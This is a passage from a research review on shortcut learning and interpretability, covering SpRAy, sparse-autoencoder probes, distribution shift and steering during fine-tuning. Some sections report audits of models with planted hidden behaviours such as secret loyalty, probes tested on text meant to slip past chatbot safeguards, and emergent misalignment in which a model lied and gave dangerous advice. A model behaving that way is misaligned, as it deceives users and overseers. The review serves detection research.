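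The study's cleanest evidence on the value of internal knowledge comes from comparing ClArC with Group DRO, because both had the same group labels. Averaged over the nine datasets, Group DRO had an average group accuracy of 71.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 48.4%. P-ClArC had a higher average group accuracy (75.2%) but no better worst-group accuracy (47.9%), while RR-ClArC was higher on both (78.9% and 60.5%). Knowing the shortcut's direction may therefore improve average group accuracy by up to 8 points and worst-group accuracy by up to 12.

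These figures probably overstate the benefit. Delzer and Bender searched many more settings for RR-ClArC than for Group DRO, and small changes in those settings could drastically change RR-ClArC's results. They also applied Group DRO to a network that usually already fit its training data perfectly, which left little loss to reduce, though they did use strong regularization. Training with Group DRO from the start, and searching its settings as thoroughly, would show how much of RR-ClArC's advantage remains.

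## Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

Researchers can use Group DRO, last-layer retraining and the ClArC methods only after somebody has identified the shortcut. This suggests a more modest use for interpretability than repairing networks. Researchers could look inside a network to learn what it relies on, then fix the problem by cleaning or rebalancing the data. Marks defended SHIFT partly on these grounds, but his team had chosen gender as the shortcut themselves. Cases in which the investigators did not know the shortcut in advance would be better evidence.

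### Sorting attribution maps into strategies

A sensible-looking attribution map for one picture does not clear a network, because that picture may not contain the shortcut. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore compares the maps for a whole dataset. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map h for every picture, either over the pixels or over the units of a deeper layer.
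2. Score how similar each map is to its nearest neighbours, for example with s_ij = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. Set all other similarities to zero.
3. Collect the scores in a matrix S and compute the first few eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors give each picture a few coordinates, and pictures with similar maps end up close together.
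4. Divide the pictures into clusters, and have a person judge whether each cluster reflects a valid strategy or a shortcut.

In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for zeros the network recognized by colour and one for those it recognized by shape. SpRAy is a borderline case of mechanism-level analysis because it separates the network's strategies without identifying the parts that carry them out.

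Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label the shortcut in their nine datasets, and got usable labels in five of them. The table shows how accurate the labels were in the group where they were least accurate.

| Dataset | Usable labels | Accuracy in the worst-labelled group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Yes | 81.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Yes | 98.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Yes | 20.0% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No | – |
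| Blond, symmetric | No | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | No | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | For one class only | 72.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Yes | 64.5% |
| Follicles | Yes | 63.4% |

The group labels were barely usable in some cases. On symmetric Smiling, the procedure assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. Correction usually worked less well with the procedure's labels than with the true ones.

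Even these results took a lot of work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the coordinates in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They also had to try different layers, because a middle layer worked best for Squares and one of the last two worked best for most other datasets. The readability of the attribution maps didn't predict the quality of the clusters, since clear maps of faces often gave poor clusters and unclear maps of Squares gave good ones. Because they knew the shortcut, they could keep adjusting until the clusters matched it. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same results.

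Some of the failures may have been discoveries of unplanted shortcuts. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped tissue images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures from one hospital. In the sample, the bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so it predicted the label. In Blond, the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of gender. Nobody had planted these cues, so they are closer than the watermark to what a developer would hope to find. But Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks depended on them, so it is unclear whether to count these findings as successes or false alarms.

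### What people notice in explanations

An early success came from making the last layer simple enough for people to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted the last layers of trained networks with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A network trained on ImageNet then used 20–30 features per class instead of 2,048, and its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. People who saw five of the features for an unnamed class tried to pick the image that the network would favour. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

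The method also exposed a problem in Debiased-BERT, a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues found that such words were now prominent in the features that counted as evidence against toxicity. They confirmed this with a purely behavioural test, adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the classifier had caught. The classifier then labelled 74.4% of these comments "non-toxic" with the sparse last layer and 62.2% with the original layer.

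This is a real discovery, though researchers who already suspected that the classifier treated identity words unfairly had reason to look there. For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues paid annotators to look at pictures that activated the same feature, describe what they had in common, and say whether that pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. The annotators found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. No list of the network's true shortcuts existed, so the study could not measure how many the annotators missed.

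In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with known shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if no cue switched more than 10%.

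Attribution maps could give false alarms by highlighting a cue that the network did not use. For a dog-breed task with the tag as the cue, the researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the same tagged pictures, the simplest kind of map scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not. Two of the other three kinds scored only 0.02 or 0.03 higher for the networks that relied on it.

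The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
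| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. The concept method requires someone to name each concept in advance, so it is of little use for finding an unknown shortcut. Among people who were not told about the shortcuts, the explanations still lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. Influential training pictures lowered the sound model's rating just as much, which suggests that they made people warier in general. Attribution maps did not lower the sound model's rating as much, so they may have helped a little.

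One reply was that the explanations contain the information but people cannot see it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, on simple images of shapes. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. When the shortcut was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 80% of the time when given attribution maps and 89% when given influential training examples. It did better than chance even on pictures without the square. However, it had learned from networks with the same shortcut, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

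*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026) tries to find shortcuts without a human inspector. It maps how strongly each concept inside an image classifier contributes to others, then looks for concepts that the classifier uses to recognize a class but that rarely appear with it in unbiased data. Its examples include shortcuts for the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". The method relies on statistics about what normally appears together, so its results depend on the choice of reference data. If every reference photograph of a waterbird showed water, the method would not flag water as a shortcut.

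### Finding faults in text datasets

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to search for shortcuts, because people can read descriptions of the latents without deciding beforehand what to look for. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to train probes that detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They took harmful examples from one dataset, HarmBench, and harmless ones from another, Alpaca. They then ranked the latents by the difference in average activation between the two datasets and inspected those at the top.

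One of the best latents for separating the collections seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that only the harmless collection contained questions, while all the harmful requests were instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned these cues instead of harmful intent, so they standardized the formatting before training. This example fits the case for discovery, in which researchers use internal analysis to find a fault and an ordinary edit to the data to repair it.

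How much the latents contributed is uncertain. Smith and colleagues wrote that with only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks unless they had read the data by hand. But they also thought they could plausibly have found the faults without latents, given more time. Counting punctuation marks in the two collections would probably have shown the difference in questions. The latents also revealed a property of the data, not of a particular network. Smith and colleagues point out that developers could use a small model's latents to check a dataset before training a larger model on it.

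*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one autoencoder latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then trained an ordinary linear probe on the same task and ran it on 2.8 million words and word fragments of general text. The probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so reading its top examples would have exposed the same fault in the dataset.

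They found a similar result for CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. The ordinary probe led to the same conclusion. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Measured against the corrected labels, all the classifiers were about equally accurate overall, but the latent was considerably more accurate than the probe on the sentences that had been mislabelled.

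The simple baseline in these comparisons also reads activations, so the results are stronger evidence against needing sparse autoencoders than against examining a network's internals. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that latents can separate several cues, whereas a single probe blends them into one score. But a latent's description can be wrong. One latent with an AUC of 0.989 on a task about Italy did respond to Italian concepts, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", which would have led anyone who trusted it to report a shortcut that did not exist.

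### Searching from the outside

Behavioural discovery can begin with the data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, flags an attribute as suspicious if knowing it changes the probability of a label, as the word "she" does for "nurse" in the biased biographies. Many such attributes are harmless, and a classifier may use only some of them, so a second stage tests which ones the classifier relies on.

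Another approach, error-slice discovery, looks for groups of examples that have something in common and that a model handles badly. On a Waterbirds validation set with many birds on unusual backgrounds, it might collect the misclassified waterbirds on land, and a person could then notice the missing water. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tests such methods on a benchmark with 886 settings in which the weak group is known. It measures precision, the share of a method's top-ranked examples that belong to that group.

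This approach fails when there are too few mistakes to group, as when hardly any validation pictures break the correlation. Counterfactual pictures like those in CFKD don't depend on existing errors. The generator in Delzer and Bender's study can make several versions of each picture. It blocks changes it has already used, so each new version has to alter something else. In principle, this could reveal several shortcuts. But a person who understands the subject still has to be able to see the changes, and some in the tissue images were almost invisible.

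Researchers can test a network on data from another site without a generator or a theory about the shortcut. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia classifier on X-rays from Indiana and found that it had a problem before anyone could explain it. A balanced test set can be just as revealing (the network for symmetric Squares fell from 97.5% accuracy in validation to chance), but only someone who already suspected the background could have built that one. When performance falls on data from another site, internal analysis may help to find the reason.

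### Tests in which the investigator does not know the answer

The largest recent blind tests use language models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model about its behaviour does not reveal it. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that did well on their own did not help the agent, so a tool's score in isolation is weak evidence that it would help an investigator.

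Internal tools have done better in narrower tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On three tasks in which a model keeps a secret, this method beat every other internal method, and on two of them it matched or beat the best behavioural method. That behavioural method simply had the model complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

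Neither result settles the question for shortcuts, because a planted behaviour may leave stronger or weaker traces than a cue picked up from ordinary data. In *AuditBench*, how hard a behaviour was to find depended heavily on how researchers had trained it in. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that a tool's benefit on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

A fair test of discovery would not tell investigators what the shortcut is or what kind of cue it involves. Groups with and without access to the model's internals would get the same data, time and computing power. *Would this change your answer?* follows part of this design by scoring each tool on how much better an agent does with it than with no tools. For dataset shortcuts, the group without internal access should be free to count words, group errors and alter inputs, since internal analysis would have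 to beat these methods.

The test would also need models without serious shortcuts, so that the researchers could count false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 classifiers have a serious shortcut, and a tool flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Of its 26 alarms, 18 would be false. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark's success rates do not show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports both missed shortcuts and false alarms. Its method detected 79% of planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms on datasets without one. Within datasets that had a shortcut in one class, it identified the unaffected classes with 83% accuracy.

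Among studies of image shortcuts, the one by Adebayo and colleagues came closest to this design. Its participants did not know the shortcut, one group saw no explanations, and models without the shortcut served as a comparison. Repeating the study with sparse autoencoders, and with a control group that can run its own behavioural tests, would be a much better way to measure the value of studying internals to find shortcuts than another search for a watermark that the researchers had added themselves.

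## Reading internal signals on unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also use a network's activations to monitor it, for example by training a probe to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Such a probe is useful only if it keeps working when people phrase their requests in new ways. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it uses every number in the activation, so it can combine thousands of weak cues, including some that match the label only by accident. A sparse probe uses only a few latents of a sparse autoencoder. If those latents represent the concepts that matter, such as violence or danger, the probe is less able to rely on weak spurious cues and should transfer better to new data.

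### Sparse probes against dense ones

Smith and colleagues were testing this hypothesis when they noticed the question-mark fault. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google, using 4,046 examples, and kept 1,014 from the same sources for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and were disguised in ways the training examples were not. Some harmful requests included text meant to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and some harmless requests included harmful-sounding text.

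The result was the opposite of what they had predicted. The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a sparse probe was almost perfect on the validation data but clearly worse on the shifted data.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had been trained on general text, not conversations. Fine-tuning it on chats closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training a new one entirely on chats did no better. The rest of the gap may be due to information that autoencoders leave out. Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which omits the error term. On familiar test data, this probe's AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, but on the shifted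 data it was 0.048 lower.

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, each with its own latent. They now think this assumption may be false, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right concepts. They also point out that shortcuts may have latents as clear as those for the core features. A latent for question marks is as sparse and readable as one for violence, so limiting the number of latents a probe can use doesn't favor the violence latent.

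Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same idea on eight tasks. They translated the test examples into another language for three tasks, and altered the names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters for another three. The last two tasks used harder versions of a grammar benchmark and of a benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Sparse probes often did worse than dense ones on the shifted examples.

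The researchers considered two explanations for the sparse probes' drop in AUC under the shift: the probes might rely on latents that represent shortcuts, or on relevant latents that stop working on shifted data. To test the first, they had a language model rank each probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so shortcut latents were not the main problem.

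One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A person using SHIFT would have reasonably kept this latent, because its description matched the task and was accurate for English text.

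Sparse probes do not always lose. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a question can be answered from the passage that comes with it. On the dataset used for training, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and the dense probe about 90%. The results on other datasets varied:

- On similar questions from another source, a few of the best latents matched the dense probe.
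- On equations, some of which lacked a value needed to solve them, several latents and the dense probe did well.
- On yes/no questions, the latents did badly.
- On questions about people who might or might not be famous, the dense probe did badly and a few latents did considerably better.

The last result shows that a latent can transfer where a dense probe fails. But a developer would have to know which latent to choose, and accuracy on the training dataset was a poor guide. At an earlier layer, three of the other datasets had good latents, but these were not the ones selected using the original training data. Combining several latents raised accuracy on familiar data but did not improve on the best single latent on unfamiliar data. To choose well, a developer would have needed labelled data from after the shift, which they could also use to retrain the dense probe.

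### What sparsity can guarantee

A theorem from 2026 makes clear when a rule that uses few features should transfer. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider inputs with n features and a true rule that depends on at most k of them. A developer looks for a rule that also uses at most k features and fits all the training examples. The number of examples needed is, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

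(d + k log n) / ε

Here d measures how flexible the rules are once the k features have been chosen, and ε is the error rate the developer will accept. With that many examples, every such rule very probably has an error rate of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on any test distribution where the features used by the learned rule or the true rule have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way. Searching among more features adds little to the number of examples needed, since going from 16,000 latents to 131,000 raises k log n by only about a fifth.

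The condition has to cover the features that the learned rule uses as well as those that the true rule uses. Suppose the true label is x₁, and a second feature x₂ is 0 in every training example. A rule that predicts 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise, fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is always 1 in the test data, the rule is always wrong, even though nothing about x₁ has changed.

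This explains how a sparse probe can fail. The "living room" latent is a single feature, but its distribution changes completely when the text is in French, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Sparsity also doesn't help choose between a core feature and a shortcut that agree on every training example. In Waterbirds without the two rare groups, a rule that uses only the background is as sparse as one that uses only the bird.

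Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few features. A dense linear probe depends only on an activation's position along one direction, so it is as simple as a rule can be by this standard. In this version, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to n instead of log n. With enough data, both kinds of probe have a guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that sparse probes should beat dense ones. Each guarantee requires different parts of the activations to stay the same.

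A small experiment in the same paper shows the benefit and limits of using fewer features. Models trained on data from California were tested on data from Texas to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models differed in the strength of a penalty that sets the weights of less useful columns to zero. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts the two classes equally.

| Columns used, of 711 | New data from California | Texas |
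|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest model was about 10 points less accurate in Texas, and there was no sign of this in the California results. However, a developer who chose the penalty by accuracy in California would have gotten a model with about 449 columns, whose accuracy in Texas was only 0.6 points below the best result there. The sparsest model did worse than this one. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the columns it keeps, so the experiment does not show whether the gain came from using fewer columns or from smaller weights.

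### New combinations of familiar concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures to how networks pack concepts together. A network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions if only a few are active at once. The concepts' directions then overlap, so concepts can interfere when they occur together for the first time.

For example, suppose a network represents three concepts in two dimensions: A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (−0.8, −0.6). In the training data, B occurs alone, with A, or with C, which gives the activations (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−0.8, 0.4). A probe that checks whether the first number is above 0.5 detects A perfectly on this data. If A and C then occur together, the activation is (0.2, −0.6) and the probe misses A. But someone who knows the three directions, and that at most two concepts are active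 and none has a negative strength, can still work out from this activation that A and C are present.

In simulations of this kind of shift with up to 10,000 concepts, a slow search given the true directions led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which have to learn the directions, did no better than a dense probe. Neither giving them more data nor using their learned directions in the slow search closed the gap, so the learned directions were the main problem. With up to 500 concepts, an older method for learning directions reached 92%, against 83% for the dense probe, but it fell behind the probe with many more concepts.

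It is uncertain how far this applies to real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on real activations only with familiar data, because no public benchmark of ordinary text holds out known combinations of concepts. On eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, the dense probe 95.6% and the sparse autoencoder 94.6%. Their theory predicts that dense probes fail on new combinations, but Smith and colleagues' dense probe was almost perfect on its shifted data. Perhaps the disguises in that test did not produce the kind of interference that the simulations did.

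Another possible remedy is to change the autoencoder's training text. If two concepts usually occur together, an autoencoder can save latents by merging them, but the merged latent is of little use when one concept appears without the other. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the words with "..." to break up these pairings (*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, 2026). On the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, the average AUC of sparse probes rose by 1.48% for one small language model and 2.4% for another. Dense probes on the original activations still did better for both models.

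### Predicting which answers are wrong

Instead of classifying inputs, an internal signal can indicate whether the model's own answer is likely to be right. The best evidence that knowing the mechanism helps with this comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

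1. State an algorithm for the task and its intermediate variables. Here, the model has to work out whether the answer is the first or the second name, so the variable is the position of the answer.
2. Locate the variable. Using pairs of familiar sentences, search for a few directions in the activations that control it, so that moving this part of an activation from one sentence to another changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.
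3. Given a new sentence, take the same part of its activation and transplant it into several familiar sentences.
4. Count how often the answers agree with the algorithm. If the model chose the first name in the new sentence, the transplant should also make it choose the first name in a sentence that begins "When Anna and Tom".

The transplant replaces the activation h of a familiar sentence with

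h′ = h − Ph + Ph_new

where P projects onto the directions found in the second step and h_new is the activation for the new sentence. The score is the share of transplants that produce the expected answer.

A model may reach an answer by its usual algorithm or in some accidental way. If it used the algorithm, the variable should have a clear value that works when transplanted into any sentence. If it didn't, the transplanted value will probably be unclear, and the answers will disagree. The method doesn't need the correct answer for the new sentence or any examples of wrong answers, but it does need a known algorithm, pairs of inputs for locating the variable, and several extra runs of the model for each prediction.

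Huang and colleagues tested counterfactual simulation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks and two shifts for each. They chose shifts that lowered the model's accuracy. They compared the method with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own words) and with probes trained to predict whether an answer was right. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. The table shows the AUC for predicting which answers are right on six of the ten.

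| Task and shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence, best version | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name comes next? Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions, another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
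| Factual questions, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, new wording | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The advantage was largest on the first two tasks, for which researchers already knew the algorithm in detail. For the exam questions, which range from law to abstract algebra, researchers know only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. Confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on familiar exam questions (0.810 against 0.785) and only slightly worse on questions with distracting text. Knowing how to read the answer also mattered. On the price task, a version that compared only the first few words of the output scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

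Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels for right and wrong answers, on different parts of the activations. Averaged over the ten shifts, the probe on the part that carries the causal variable did best, with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 for the parts outside the causal variable. But when the researchers reworded the sentences with names, the probe on the causal variable scored 0.67, lower than the 0.75 for the probe on the other parts.

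The comparison doesn't include a behavioural method that uses the same knowledge of the algorithm. Someone who can state the algorithm could swap the names in the new sentence and check whether the answer changes as it should. This would also test whether the model is following the algorithm, without access to its activations. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how much of the method's success comes from looking inside the model and how much comes from knowing how the task works.

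The benefit of predicting failures depends on what people do with the warnings. A method with an AUC of about 0.86 might catch 80% of the wrong answers while also flagging 25% of the right ones. If the model is 91% accurate, as on prices in the new currency format, 1,000 answers include 90 wrong ones. The method would flag 72 of those and about 228 right answers. If people checked all 300 flagged answers, the remaining 700 would be about 97% accurate. If nobody could check them, the developer would have to withhold all 300 to get the same accuracy on the rest.

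### Patterns that predict without causing

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably signal how it will behave. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a signal that does not fit this rule. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
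- The nesting rule also requires that every closing parenthesis has an earlier opening one to match it.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "())". Only the counting rule accepts ")(", and the researchers saved strings like it for the test. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed on the test strings, where most followed one of the two rules.

The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the networks' attention heads, using only familiar strings. A head's attention weights show which symbols it draws information from. Some heads distinguished positions by whether the string up to that point had more closing parentheses than opening ones. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the test strings. The attention patterns improved predictions of whether a network would apply the rule, even when the researchers already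 knew its training settings, such as the number of layers.

Ablation, however, showed that some types of these heads suppress the nesting rule instead of supporting it. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turn statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a network would apply to new sentences, but ablating the pattern did not change how the network handled those sentences.

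The two studies can both be right because they predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict whether individual answers from one model are right, and a part that the model does not use is unlikely to indicate this. Li and colleagues predict which rule a network has learned by comparing it with many others. An attention pattern can reflect that learning even if the network no longer needs the pattern. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different tolerance for painkillers.

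A developer with one large model and no list of the rules it might have learned could not check such a pattern in the same way. For parentheses, a behavioural test is also much easier, since a few strings like ")(" show which rule the model learned. The result matters most when nobody can write down the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

The experiment also produced networks that would be hard to assess from familiar data by any method. A few single-layer networks judged the test strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on. Ablation on familiar strings may not reveal such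 leftover rules, since its effects there were only weakly correlated with its effects on the test strings.

### When the explanation no longer fits

A shift can also make an explanation of the network less accurate. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations on familiar data, and new inputs may produce activations along other directions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure the mismatch by

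Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

Π_new projects onto the main directions of the activations on new data, and Π_dict onto those of the autoencoder's dictionary. The paper proves that the share of the new activations that the dictionary misses, beyond what even the best dictionary of that size would miss, is roughly proportional to Δ². For example, if all the activations lie along one direction and the shift turns that direction by 30 degrees, Δ² is 0.5 and the old direction misses a quarter of the activations, measured by squared length.

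Their repair uses activations from the new data but no labels. It rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then refits it to reconstruct the new activations better. They judge explanations by ablating the features an explanation marks as important and measuring how much the model's output changes. By this measure, the repaired dictionaries matched or outperformed those retrained on the new data, across several models and shifts.

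The repair does not change the first half of the autoencoder, so each input activates the same latents as strongly as before. The repair therefore cannot help a sparse probe, which uses only the strengths of the latents, and the "living room" latent would still not respond to French. Lim and colleagues note that the latents may still change in meaning, because the directions they stand for have changed.

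## Controlling what a language model learns from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and capital letters. Afterwards, the model tended to answer other kinds of questions in Spanish and capitals too.

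A developer might want a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Selective generalization means training on examples that show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, so that the model carries only the wanted one into new situations. This is hard for the same reason as Waterbirds without its rare groups. Every training example shows both traits, and nothing in the data indicates which one to keep.

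The unwanted trait can be much worse than a change of language. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to give programmers insecure code and then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misbehaviour largely disappears if the training examples present the same code as material for a security course. So what a model learns from an answer depends on the request before it.

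### Requesting the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting uses this deliberately. Developers fine-tune the model on examples that include an instruction requesting the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. The method is behavioural, since it changes only the text of the examples.

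This is probably because the instruction already makes the model likely to show the trait. If the model gives probability p to answering in Spanish, the loss for that choice is −ln p, and training pushes up the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. The instruction might raise p from 0.01 to 0.99, which would reduce 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.01. Training then does little to make Spanish the default, but it still teaches the model to use capitals, because the instruction doesn't make them more likely.

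Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment in which "Alice" stood for capital letters.

The method can also suppress an ordinary shortcut. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this correlation. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher made it much more accurate on the test data than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named food or shoe size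 instead did much worse, so the gain depended on what the instruction said.

Like SHIFT, this needs no example that breaks the correlation, but somebody has to know the shortcut and describe it well. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, no instruction elicited the behaviour, so this pattern could not be used to choose one. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a test of whether a model agrees with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

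### Adding or removing a direction during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations. Researchers estimate a direction v for the unwanted trait by prompting the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracting the average activations. During fine-tuning they add that direction to every activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the added vector. The vector supplies the trait during fine-tuning, so the weights don't have to change to produce it, and developers remove the vector before using the model. This is a mechanism-level method because it depends on finding what represents the trait. It may have side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that earlier work favouring the method had not checked whether it affects a model's refusals of harmful requests.

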